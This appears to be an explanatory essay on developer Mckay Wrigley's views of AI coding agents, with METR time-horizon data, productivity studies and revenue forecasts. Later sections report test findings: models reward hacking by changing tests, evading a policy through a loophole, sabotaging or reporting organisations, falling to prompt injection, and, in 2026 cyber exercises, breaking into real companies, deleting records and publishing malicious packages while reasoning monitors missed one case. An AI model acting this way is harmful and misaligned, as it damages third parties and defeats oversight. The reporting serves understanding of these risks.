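# Mckay Wrigley's views on near-term AI transformation and AGI

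## Who Mckay Wrigley is and what he says is coming

Mckay Wrigley is a software developer who teaches people to use AI to write software and do other computer work. He makes video tutorials and courses, publishes free code and writes about new AI models. In late 2025, he argued in *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5* (Wrigley, 2025) that AI had become good enough to carry out long tasks on a person's behalf, and that people who tried this would not go back to their old way of working. Claude Opus 4.5 is a model made by Anthropic. Most of what Wrigley expects extends what he has watched these tools do on his own computer.

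### Projects and commercial interest

One of Wrigley's projects is Chatbot UI, a free chat interface for language models. Vercel's *Chatbot UI* page, from which developers can put their own copy online, describes it as "A ChatGPT clone for running locally in your browser." Users supply their own OpenAI key, and OpenAI bills them for the model's answers.

He created the project's public code repository on GitHub on 11 March 2023, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Ecosyste.ms' *mckaywrigley/chatbot-ui*, an entry in an index of open-source software, 31,158 people had starred, or bookmarked, the project by May 2025, and other developers had made 8,801 copies of it to modify. The code had by then gone nine months without an update, but people kept starring it, and a later listing, SourcePulse's *chatbot-ui*, gives a total of 32,299. Stars measure attention better than use,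 but few individual developers get this much attention.

Ecosyste.ms lists JoinTakeoff.com as the homepage for Chatbot UI, so developers who come for the free program also find a link to a teaching business. Takeoff offers courses on AI coding tools, including Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude Code, Anthropic's program for handing coding work to its models. Wrigley created the Claude Code course. *jointakeoff.com* (2025), an entry in an online directory of AI products, lists a free plan and a paid plan starting at $25 a month. It also repeats a figure of "over 20,000 builders" in Takeoff's community. The size of the business is hard to judge, because that figure doesn't separate paying customers from everyone else and the same entry puts the site's traffic in autumn 2025 at only about 4,200 visits a month.

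Wrigley makes courses on coding agents, so he benefits when more people want to use them, and benefits more when those people feel they need lessons. He tells his readers that failures with agents can still be a "skill-issue" and that they should take the time to learn. This may well be true, but he also has an interest in readers believing it. One section of the essay is headed "Long Anthropic". In traders' slang, being "long" on a company means betting that its value will rise. Wrigley does not say there whether he owns a stake in Anthropic or takes money from it.

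This gives readers some reason to discount his enthusiasm for products already on sale, though it doesn't make his reports false. It gives them much less reason to expect a bias towards any particular date for more advanced AI, since people buy a course on Claude Code for what the tool can do now.

### The July 2025 tutorial: agents and harnesses

In July 2025 Wrigley published a video of about an hour on using Claude Code with Obsidian, a note-taking program. Alastair (2025) summarized the video in a newsletter piece, *How To 10X Your Notes*, and reported starting to use Claude Code because of it. Obsidian stores each note as a plain text file on the user's computer. Claude Code can read and change these files as easily as code, so Wrigley reasoned that a tool for programmers could also do research and office work. He told viewers, "We're going to extrapolate its coding capabilities so we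 can use it for anything."

One of Wrigley's demonstrations features an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser, where an ordinary chatbot could only explain how to do it. He first had Claude Code pick a topic and write a note about it, and it chose the Fibonacci sequence. He then cleared the conversation, so the model no longer had access to the earlier exchange, and asked for a maths folder with the related files in it. Claude Code searched the notes, identified the one on Fibonacci as mathematics, created the folder and moved the file, asking his permission at each step.

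A language model on its own only produces text. To move a file, it needs other software, called a harness, that provides a set of tools, runs the one the model selects, returns the result and lets it select again. The harness includes everything around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can work as an agent. Claude Code is a harness, and the Claude model inside it is a separate component that Anthropic can replace with a newer one.

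Much of the tutorial is about adjusting the harness. As Alastair recounts, Wrigley has Claude Code create a file of standing rules, which the harness inserts into every request. When he adds the line "do not use tags", the agent stops tagging his notes, in that session and in later ones. He writes short command files so that he can run a prompt he uses every day by typing a single word. He also shows plan mode, in which the agent researches a task and proposes a list of steps, but changes nothing until the user approves them. In his example, he asks it to read Anthropic's documentation and work out how to build automations with it, rejects the first plan because he wants the results in a separate note, and approves the revised version.

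Wrigley's claims in these demonstrations are limited to what a person with a Claude subscription, then starting at $20 a month, could do that same day. His main advice on working habits is to talk to the model instead of typing. He says speaking is about four times faster, and he sometimes rambles for three or four minutes about a feature he wants and lets the model interpret it.

### AGI and timelines

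Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions are much more demanding. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 about an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" that would also carry out tasks by itself.

An impressive agent can still fall well short of AGI. When the agent Manus drew wide attention in early 2025, The Independent judged that it met neither Amodei's definition of AGI nor that of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because it consisted of several models working together, including Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. That reason is weak, because AGI depends on what a system can do, however many parts it has. But the newspaper was right to distinguish Manus from AGI. Booking a trip or building a website from one instruction shows that a system can finish those tasks, and most intellectual work involves many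 others.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It needs both a level and a date, but public talk about AGI often includes only one. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collects examples from the heads of the leading companies. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", which gives a level but no date. Amodei said the same month that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years off. A year later he said that if the exponential trend continued, it could not be more than "a few years" before AI was better than humans at essentially everything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in autumn 2024 that it could come in as little as ten years, and by the following January he had cut his estimate to between three and five. Amodei's and Hassabis's estimates are short timelines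 in the usual sense, and people will know roughly when to check whether they were right.

### The December 2025 essay

Wrigley's essay on Opus 4.5 is undated, but he probably wrote it in the first week of December 2025. He had used the model for about two weeks, it had come out "right before Thanksgiving", and the NeurIPS machine learning conference was taking place that week. The essay mixes several kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph, and they need separating because they differ so much in scope.

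Most of it is about what AI could do at the time. Wrigley calls Opus 4.5 the best model for both code and agents, "and it's not close". He compares it to a Waymo, a driverless taxi that takes a passenger to a destination without further instruction. He places it third among what he calls unlocks, models that each open up a new way of working: GPT-4 for chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code, and Opus 4.5 for agents. He gives the harness, the software around the model, nearly as much credit as the model itself, and recommends the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. He argues more broadly that much of a model's value goes unused until someone builds the right tools around it.

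He also says where the model falls short. Its designs are "still not world-class", and long sessions still lose a little quality when the harness has to condense the conversation to fit the model's limits. He found computer use, in which a model operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, "still not ready for production" and somewhat of a toy.

The essay also says that AI progress "isn't slowing down", a claim about the recent past that is weaker than it may sound. The three models in Wrigley's series came out in March 2023, June 2024 and November 2025, about 15 and 17 months apart. By his own choice of milestones, then, big changes in how people work with AI had been arriving at a fairly even pace. This is evidence that progress isn't slowing down, but not that it is speeding up, and Wrigley doesn't claim otherwise.

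Wrigley makes more sweeping claims about how software work will change. After a few good experiences with the model, he writes, "you'll never work the same way again". The developer he describes treats the model as a coworker, gives it bigger tasks and checks on it less (he thinks most people trust it too little). His most specific example is having agents build the same feature several times and keeping only the best version. No manager would ask five programmers to do this, because four people's work would be wasted, but extra attempts by agents are cheap enough to be worth it. Wrigley calls this way of working a "perfect representation of the future of work". He also suggests having groups of agents coordinate through a shared text file, and running them on rented servers so that they work while their owner sleeps.

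All of this describes how people who keep their jobs will work. Wrigley does not say in the essay whether companies will need fewer programmers or whether wages will rise or fall. His point about the five programmers concerns their method, though a reader could take it as a hint about jobs.

Wrigley makes few claims about the economy. The largest is that the new model and its harness together hold "another OOM of new latent economic value", which builders now have to extract. OOM stands for order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Wrigley does not say ten times what, or by when, and "latent" means that the value won't be realized until somebody builds the product. The claim shows roughly how much he thinks is at stake, but it can't be checked against economic statistics. It also falls short of a forecast of transformative AI, the usual term for AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial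 revolution did. His firmest economic prediction was that Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2026 would be much higher than others thought.

The essay never uses the term AGI and gives no date or probability for it. Its closest thing to a dated forecast of AI ability is about computer use, which Wrigley calls "clearly the next major step for agents". He expected 2026 to be "a big year" for it. This forecast is vague because better models, a run of new products, or a large rise in the number of people using them would each satisfy it, and one could easily happen without the others.

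Wrigley expected that people who build software would soon routinely hand whole tasks to agents, and that agents would soon start to operate ordinary programs through the screen. If he has "short timelines", they are for these changes rather than for AGI. Someone who shares his expectations could put AGI two years away if they think each unlock removes one more thing that only people can do, or decades away if they think coding is unusually well suited to AI and other work will follow much more slowly. Wrigley does not say which view he agrees with.

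Wrigley writes that he has leaned back in his chair and laughed aloud at how good the agents are, and that Claude Code with the new model is "indistinguishable from magic". He is excited about a product he could already use, and he advises readers to use it too, which makes him an advocate of faster adoption. He does not argue in the essay that AI companies should develop more powerful models faster.

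## His evidence from using coding agents, and what studies measured

Wrigley bases his expectations mainly on about two weeks of using Opus 4.5. He uses that experience to argue for a claim about economic value, and some steps in his argument have much better support than others.

### The unhobbling argument

Wrigley's argument starts with his own observation that, with the new model, agents "can now work reliably on increasingly longer time horizons". He adds that a developer with a bad harness may as well have a bad model. If so, a developer can get more work out of the same model by improving the harness. Wrigley calls such improvements "unhobblings" and gives the example of Claude Code's plan mode, which he says makes the agent perform much better on complex tasks. This reasoning underlies his claim that another order of magnitude of economic value is available to builders.

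The word "unhobbling" comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he traced AI progress to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and unhobbling, which means removing a limit that stops a model from using ability it already has. For example, a model often gets a maths problem wrong if it has to answer immediately, but does better if it can write out its working first. Aschenbrenner also counted tools and agent software as unhobbling. He noted that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, but 14% to 23% inside an agent.

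Wrigley uses Aschenbrenner's word, but that does not commit him to Aschenbrenner's date for AGI. A person can believe that better tools get more out of a model without having an opinion on when models will match people at most intellectual work. The two also use "order of magnitude" differently. Aschenbrenner counted factors of ten in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, while Wrigley counts them in economic value, which depends on both what a model can do and what people will pay for.

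Some direct evidence suggests that the harness matters. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, memory, better handling of long conversations and teams of subagents together raised the model's score on a research test by almost 15 percentage points. The test is Anthropic's own, but it separates the effect of the tools from that of the model. It doesn't measure how much improvement is left. Each unhobbling proves, after the fact, that a model had unused ability, and Wrigley gives no way to estimate how much remains.

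### What other users reported

Many programmers noticed a change at about the same time. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, gathered ten posts under the tag "november-2025-inflection". In January 2026 he wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now handle many much harder coding problems. He credits models from two companies, so there is less reason to suspect him than Wrigley of simply liking Anthropic's products. He had also used an OpenAI agent to translate a web-page parsing library from Python into JavaScript in four and a half hours.

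Willison quotes several others. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, a sceptic, tried to break the new models with tasks that would have taken him months, and found that they kept doing them correctly. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, cleaned up a large, awkward data set for a friend, a job he would once have charged $350,000 for. He did this kind of work in the evenings and at weekends on a $200-a-month subscription. Wrigley's factor of ten would be a low estimate if Ford's old prices measured economic value.

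Some early users were less impressed. Every's *A Feast of Takes on Opus 4.5* (2025), a newsletter's collection of reactions, includes one from Jason Lee, a Berkeley professor who tested the model on machine learning research. Lee found it weak at mathematical reasoning and prone to making subtly wrong claims, and ranked it behind its rivals from OpenAI and Google. The newsletter's own staff had mixed results. One of them ran 11 coding projects in six hours without the model going off course, but when another gave it a draft to edit, it found seven problems, compared with 47 for the older Sonnet.

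Sam Altman predicted that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produced. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this had not happened. He agreed that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become very good at programming, but said no equivalent had appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website.

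Wrigley and Newport are fairly close on the facts, even though Wrigley's claim that Opus 4.5 and its harness made "the year of agents" true seems to contradict Newport. Wrigley's evidence comes overwhelmingly from code and text files, and he too thought that agents operating a computer through its screen weren't ready. But Wrigley expects builders to extend the success in programming to other work, while Newport wants to wait until they have.

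Personal reports are good evidence that something is possible. If an agent translates a library and the result passes the library's tests, that one case shows agents can do it. When many experienced people report the same change within weeks, they probably didn't all imagine it, though reading each other's posts may have influenced them.

These reports are poor evidence of how often agents succeed, because people choose which tasks to try and are more likely to write about surprising results. They also rarely include a comparison. Willison got a lot of work done over a weekend with a preview of Opus 4.5. When his access ran out, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He described this on launch day in a post about why new models were getting harder to evaluate. Six weeks later, he called the same model part of a turning point. Both impressions may be accurate,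 since a model can matter most on tasks its user hasn't yet thought of trying, but two weeks of use could have supported either one.

### Time horizons and the word "reliably"

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizons", which provide a rough test of Wrigley's word "reliably". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. It isn't how long an agent can run by itself, and agents that succeed at a task are usually several times faster than a person.

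METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It then has the AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as:

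p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In December 2025 METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. With these figures, the formula gives the model about a 71% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour. That is impressive for an agent working alone, but most people wouldn't call it reliable.

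A user could still find a coding agent reliable. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who has learned which tasks suit a model can mostly assign those, and will see far fewer failures than the average suggests. Wrigley had been using coding agents for a long time, so his experience and METR's numbers may both be right.

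These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval around that first estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In January 2026, one of the main researchers on the time horizon work wrote for METR that they had "no idea" whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. Later that month METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the estimate to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

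In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. A METR researcher explained that the mistake had made the curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter and generally lowered 80% horizons. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is therefore probably somewhat too low. Two days after the correction, Cotra (2026) gave the model's 50% horizon as about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

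Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out about two and a half months later. METR's corrected 50% horizon for it is 11 hours 59 minutes, and the 80% horizon works out to about 70 minutes. Both figures are more than double the first estimates for Opus 4.5, but the 50% horizon is still about ten times the 80% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that of 19 software tasks METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and only four reliably.

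METR considers any time horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the 2026 tasks, so its published horizons don't give a dependable figure for the strongest current models. In November 2026 it revised its tests and added much longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress was still exponential on some abilities, but that models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

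Outside analysts who checked the method trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The analysis also found that a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls near the top of that range, where a small change in performance could move it a long way.

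METR's data also bear on Wrigley's claim that the harness matters almost as much as the model. When METR switched to new testing software, it ran five models in both the old setup and the new one. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes in the old setup and 270 in the new, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had horizons of 9 and 6 minutes. Changing the model made far more difference than switching between two competent harnesses. A very bad harness could still ruin a good model's results, and Wrigley may have meant only that.

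Horizons also vary by kind of work. The METR author estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. Applied to Opus 4.5, that ratio would reduce a horizon of nearly five hours to about three to seven minutes. This largely explains how Wrigley could laugh with delight at his coding agent in the same season that Newport watched another agent struggle with a menu.

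Real work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For the best models in September 2026, the projection gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison isn't exact, because Naam reconstructed the projection from other benchmarks and the companies' employees may have given the models some impossible tasks. But even a large correction would leave a wide gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees.

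### Programmers' speed and output

To measure how much faster a person works with an agent, researchers need to compare people working with and without AI, which a time horizon doesn't do. The best-known such comparison is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), for which METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large software projects they already knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

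This result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, well before Opus 4.5, and worked on projects where their own knowledge was hard to beat. METR later ran a follow-up with newer tools, and its estimates moved towards a speed-up. But by then many developers were keeping tasks out of the study if they didn't want to do them without AI, which made the comparison unreliable.

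The finding about self-perception has held up better. Wrigley had named Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that opened up AI coding, yet developers using it and its successor were wrong about whether the models sped them up or slowed them down. A developer who feels much faster with Opus 4.5 may well be right, but that feeling is weak evidence of a real speedup.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This supports Wrigley's view that a better model can noticeably change how much a person gets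 done. However, the trial was small, used a single task with an easily measured goal, and doesn't show how either group would have compared with people using no AI.

Even when a tool speeds up coding, the economic gain can be much smaller, because writing code is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review and test the changes, and deal with users. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed for a release. Doubling the speed of coding would make the whole job only about 18% faster, and even instantaneous coding would make it only about 43% faster. To gain more, a firm has to speed up the other steps too. Agents can help with some of these, and Wrigley tells readers to use them that way, but a reviewer who has to understand each change can easily become the next bottleneck.

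More software also isn't worth much unless people want it. Users have limited time, and programmers have usually built the most valuable features first. A consultancy would once have charged $350,000 for the work Ford did for a friend, but the friend might never have paid that much. And if any programmer can do such a job in a weekend, competition will push its price down. Customers may benefit a lot, though they will spend less. So agents could produce ten times as much code, or code that would once have cost ten times as much, while adding far less than ten times the economic value.

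## His case for trusting agents more, and the risks

If reviewing an agent's work is the bottleneck, one way to go faster is to review less of it, and Wrigley recommends this.

### The advice

Wrigley tells readers to treat the model as a coworker, give it bigger tasks, and "look over its shoulder less". He wants people to trust it more than they think they should, because he believes this trains them for the way everyone will soon work. The idea behind this is sensible, because people tend to judge what AI can do by the last model they tried, and that judgment can be out of date within months. Someone who only assigns tasks they know an agent can do won't find out when it can do harder ones.

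Wrigley qualifies this by saying that users should occasionally have to reduce their trust, and that if they never do, they aren't trusting the model enough. But users who check an agent's work less also find fewer of its mistakes, so they may not realize when they should trust it less.

Wrigley presents giving agents harder tasks and supervising them less as one habit, but a person can do either without the other. Someone who gives an agent a hard task and reviews the result carefully will learn a lot about what it can do. Skipping the review saves time, but the user learns much less.

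He suggests one useful precaution, though he presents it as practical advice and doesn't discuss safety. For long-running agents, he recommends a hosting service that supports sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. An agent in a sandbox can still do bad work, but it can't easily damage anything outside the sandbox.

### When a check pays for itself

Whether to check an agent's work is partly a question of cost. The average saving from a check is:

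error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error

The check is worth doing if this comes to more than the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, a reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes, and each one that gets through costs $2,000. A check then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $16, on average. If it takes 15 minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, it costs $15, so it is barely worth doing. The result depends heavily on how much a mistake costs:

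| Cost of a mistake | Average saving from a check | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1.60 | $15 | $13.40 loss |
| $2,000 | $16 | $15 | $1 gain |
| $50,000 | $400 | $15 | $385 gain |

With these figures, a check breaks even when a mistake costs $1,875. Wrigley's advice works well when a mistake costs less than that, as is probably true of many of the jobs he describes, such as trying out a design or building a first version of a feature. The user can throw away a bad result. His advice fails for jobs like changing a live customer database, where a mistake could easily cost $50,000. A check would then be worth its cost even if the agent made a serious mistake only once in 2,500 tasks.

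The numbers are illustrative, and a 1% failure rate may be optimistic for long tasks. METR's curve implies a 29% failure rate for hour-long tasks, and at that rate a check would be worthwhile whenever a mistake cost more than about $65. In practice the gap is smaller, because many failures are obvious without a proper review.

Users can also check the agent's work more cheaply. A two-minute glance that catches only 30% of the $2,000 mistakes costs $2 and saves $6, so it is a better deal than the full review. Keeping backups and keeping the agent away from anything valuable also make mistakes less expensive. If "look over its shoulder less" means replacing constant supervision with measures like these, it is good advice for a much wider range of work.

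Leaving a group of agents to work overnight, as Wrigley suggests, is riskier. If they complete 50 tasks, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, there is about a 40% chance of at least one by morning. A mistake may also do more damage, because other agents can build on it for hours before anyone looks. Users can have one agent check another's work, but two agents running on the same model may well share blind spots.

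### What testers knew about Opus 4.5

An agent can also do something its user never wanted, either on its own or because an outsider has tricked it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called the model the "most robustly aligned" it had released, and said it was probably the best-aligned leading model from any developer. A model is aligned if it acts as the people responsible for it intend. Anthropic gave its evidence in the system card, a report of about 150 pages on its tests of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card in detail in *Claude Opus 4.5* and agreed with Anthropic's assessment, "especially for practical purposes right now".

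Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 misbehaved less often than other recent leading models. It still recommended caution about letting the model act with "broad latitude and expansive affordances", meaning a lot of freedom and powerful tools. The warning concerned a rare behaviour in very extreme test scenarios. When an organization seemed to be doing something seriously wrong, the model sometimes tried to report or sabotage it. Few of Wrigley's readers are likely to put an agent in that position, so the warning counts less against his advice than it sounds.

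Anthropic tested how often Opus 4.5 would "reward hack", or meet a task's stated requirements while defeating its purpose. For example, a coding agent might change a test so that broken code passes. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.5 was most willing to reward hack when a task was impossible, and that telling it not to had little effect in those cases. People who assign harder tasks will sometimes assign impossible ones without knowing it. An agent may then return something that looks finished, and a user who has stopped checking could easily accept it.

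The model also looked for loopholes when a task was possible. In one test it played an airline's customer service agent, under a policy that prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. It found that it could upgrade the passenger's cabin first and then change the flights, because the rule would then no longer apply. The test counted this as a failure. Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving, but acknowledged that finding a way around a rule could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Mowshowitz sided with the model and thought an airline that didn't like the result should fix its rule. The loophole disappeared when Anthropic stated the policy's purpose more explicitly. An employer would give a new coworker the same kind of explanation, which takes much less time than watching every conversation.

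Outsiders can trick an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic found Opus 4.5 harder to trick this way than any other leading model. In one set of tests, a single attack worked 4.7% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would have about a 38% chance of at least one success. The model did much better in some settings. When it was operating a computer with extra time to reason, an automated attacker failed even after 200 attempts. Mowshowitz still advised users to plan to contain the damage, and called it "a terrible idea" to let the model use every website blind.

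Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude Code, and their answers help test Wrigley's comparison of agents to coworkers. Half said the model had at least doubled their productivity, and several managed more than one session at a time, much as Wrigley suggests. These are self-reports, which have misled programmers before. The employees found the model very useful as a coworker but did not think it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, although two said it came close.

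The survey mattered because Anthropic could no longer easily use test scores to rule out that Opus 4.5 could do a junior researcher's job. The model had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic relied partly on its employees' opinions. Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion but objected to the method. He argued that if a model can pass the tests without having the ability they are supposed to detect, the company needs harder tests.

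Safety tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Opus 4.5 reasoned more often than Opus 4.1 about whether it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal workings and concluded that its suspicion of being tested wasn't hiding much bad behaviour. Mowshowitz thought the results looked "a little suspiciously consistently good", though he doubted that the model was deceiving its testers.

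### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, and examined the first three in more depth. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6, but not Opus 4.5.

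All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a setup error. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

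Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

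Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had put too much weight on those statements. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model still took harmful actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

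Wrigley uses agents under very different conditions. His readers are unlikely to tell an agent to break into a computer, and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the safeguards against cyberattacks in one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether someone can trust an agent to build a feature.

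They are more relevant to the idea of leaving agents to work overnight. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack any system it could reach from the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An office agent could make a milder version of the same mistake, such as deleting files just because it has access to them. Users can reduce this risk by telling an agent what is off limits, and reduce it further by not giving it access to those things.

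The incidents also show why using AI to check AI needs care. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a separate set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. In terms of the earlier formula, such a check can catch most errors and still miss one of the most serious.

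In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were still willing to do so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain every case.

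### Acceleration, risk and regulation

Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It cites the difficulty of predicting model behavior as one reason to support "pacing", a coordinated and verifiable approach to how fast companies develop the most advanced AI.

It is unclear whether Wrigley would agree. In his essay he argues for faster adoption and does not mention pausing or regulating AI development, or the risks of misuse, misalignment or human extinction. He was reviewing a product for people who might use it, so the omission is not evidence that he dismisses these concerns.

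Wrigley's enthusiasm for Opus 4.5 doesn't reveal his position either. Mowshowitz was nearly as keen, and wrote that he needed "a very good reason not to use Opus 4.5". In the same review, he warned that alignment of this quality would not be enough for people to survive superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Wrigley also predicts that Anthropic "will keep winning", but someone can admire the company and expect it to succeed while wanting all AI companies to slow down.

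## His forecasts compared with outcomes and with other forecasters

When Wrigley wrote that Anthropic would keep winning, he also said he expected its revenue at the end of 2026 to be "much higher than everyone expects". He said it wouldn't surprise him if Anthropic passed OpenAI in valuation by early 2027.

### Anthropic's revenue and valuation

Wrigley started from Anthropic's past growth, writing that its revenue had risen tenfold in each of the last three years, from $1 million to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025. The first of those increases is a hundredfold, so his figures show only two years of tenfold growth. Amodei had recently said he wasn't sure tenfold growth would continue in 2026, and Wrigley thought he was "probably right". Wrigley therefore seems to have expected annual revenue of less than $100 billion, but well above other people's estimates.

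Those estimates were far lower. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion in its best case. Annualised revenue is what a company earns in a short recent period, scaled up to a full year.

Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. That is 2.6 times Anthropic's best case, and 6.8 times Wrigley's $10 billion for 2025 if he meant an annualised figure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, put the annualised figure at $81 billion in late November. The forecast "much higher than everyone expects" is vague, but these figures satisfy almost any reading of it.

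Growth may turn out to be tenfold after all. Pejic puts it at roughly 50% a quarter, and one more quarter at that rate would bring annualised revenue to about $102 billion. Fortune's November 2026 report on the company's accounts gives revenue of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. On that figure, revenue rose about twelvefold in twelve months, so Wrigley and Amodei may both have been too cautious.

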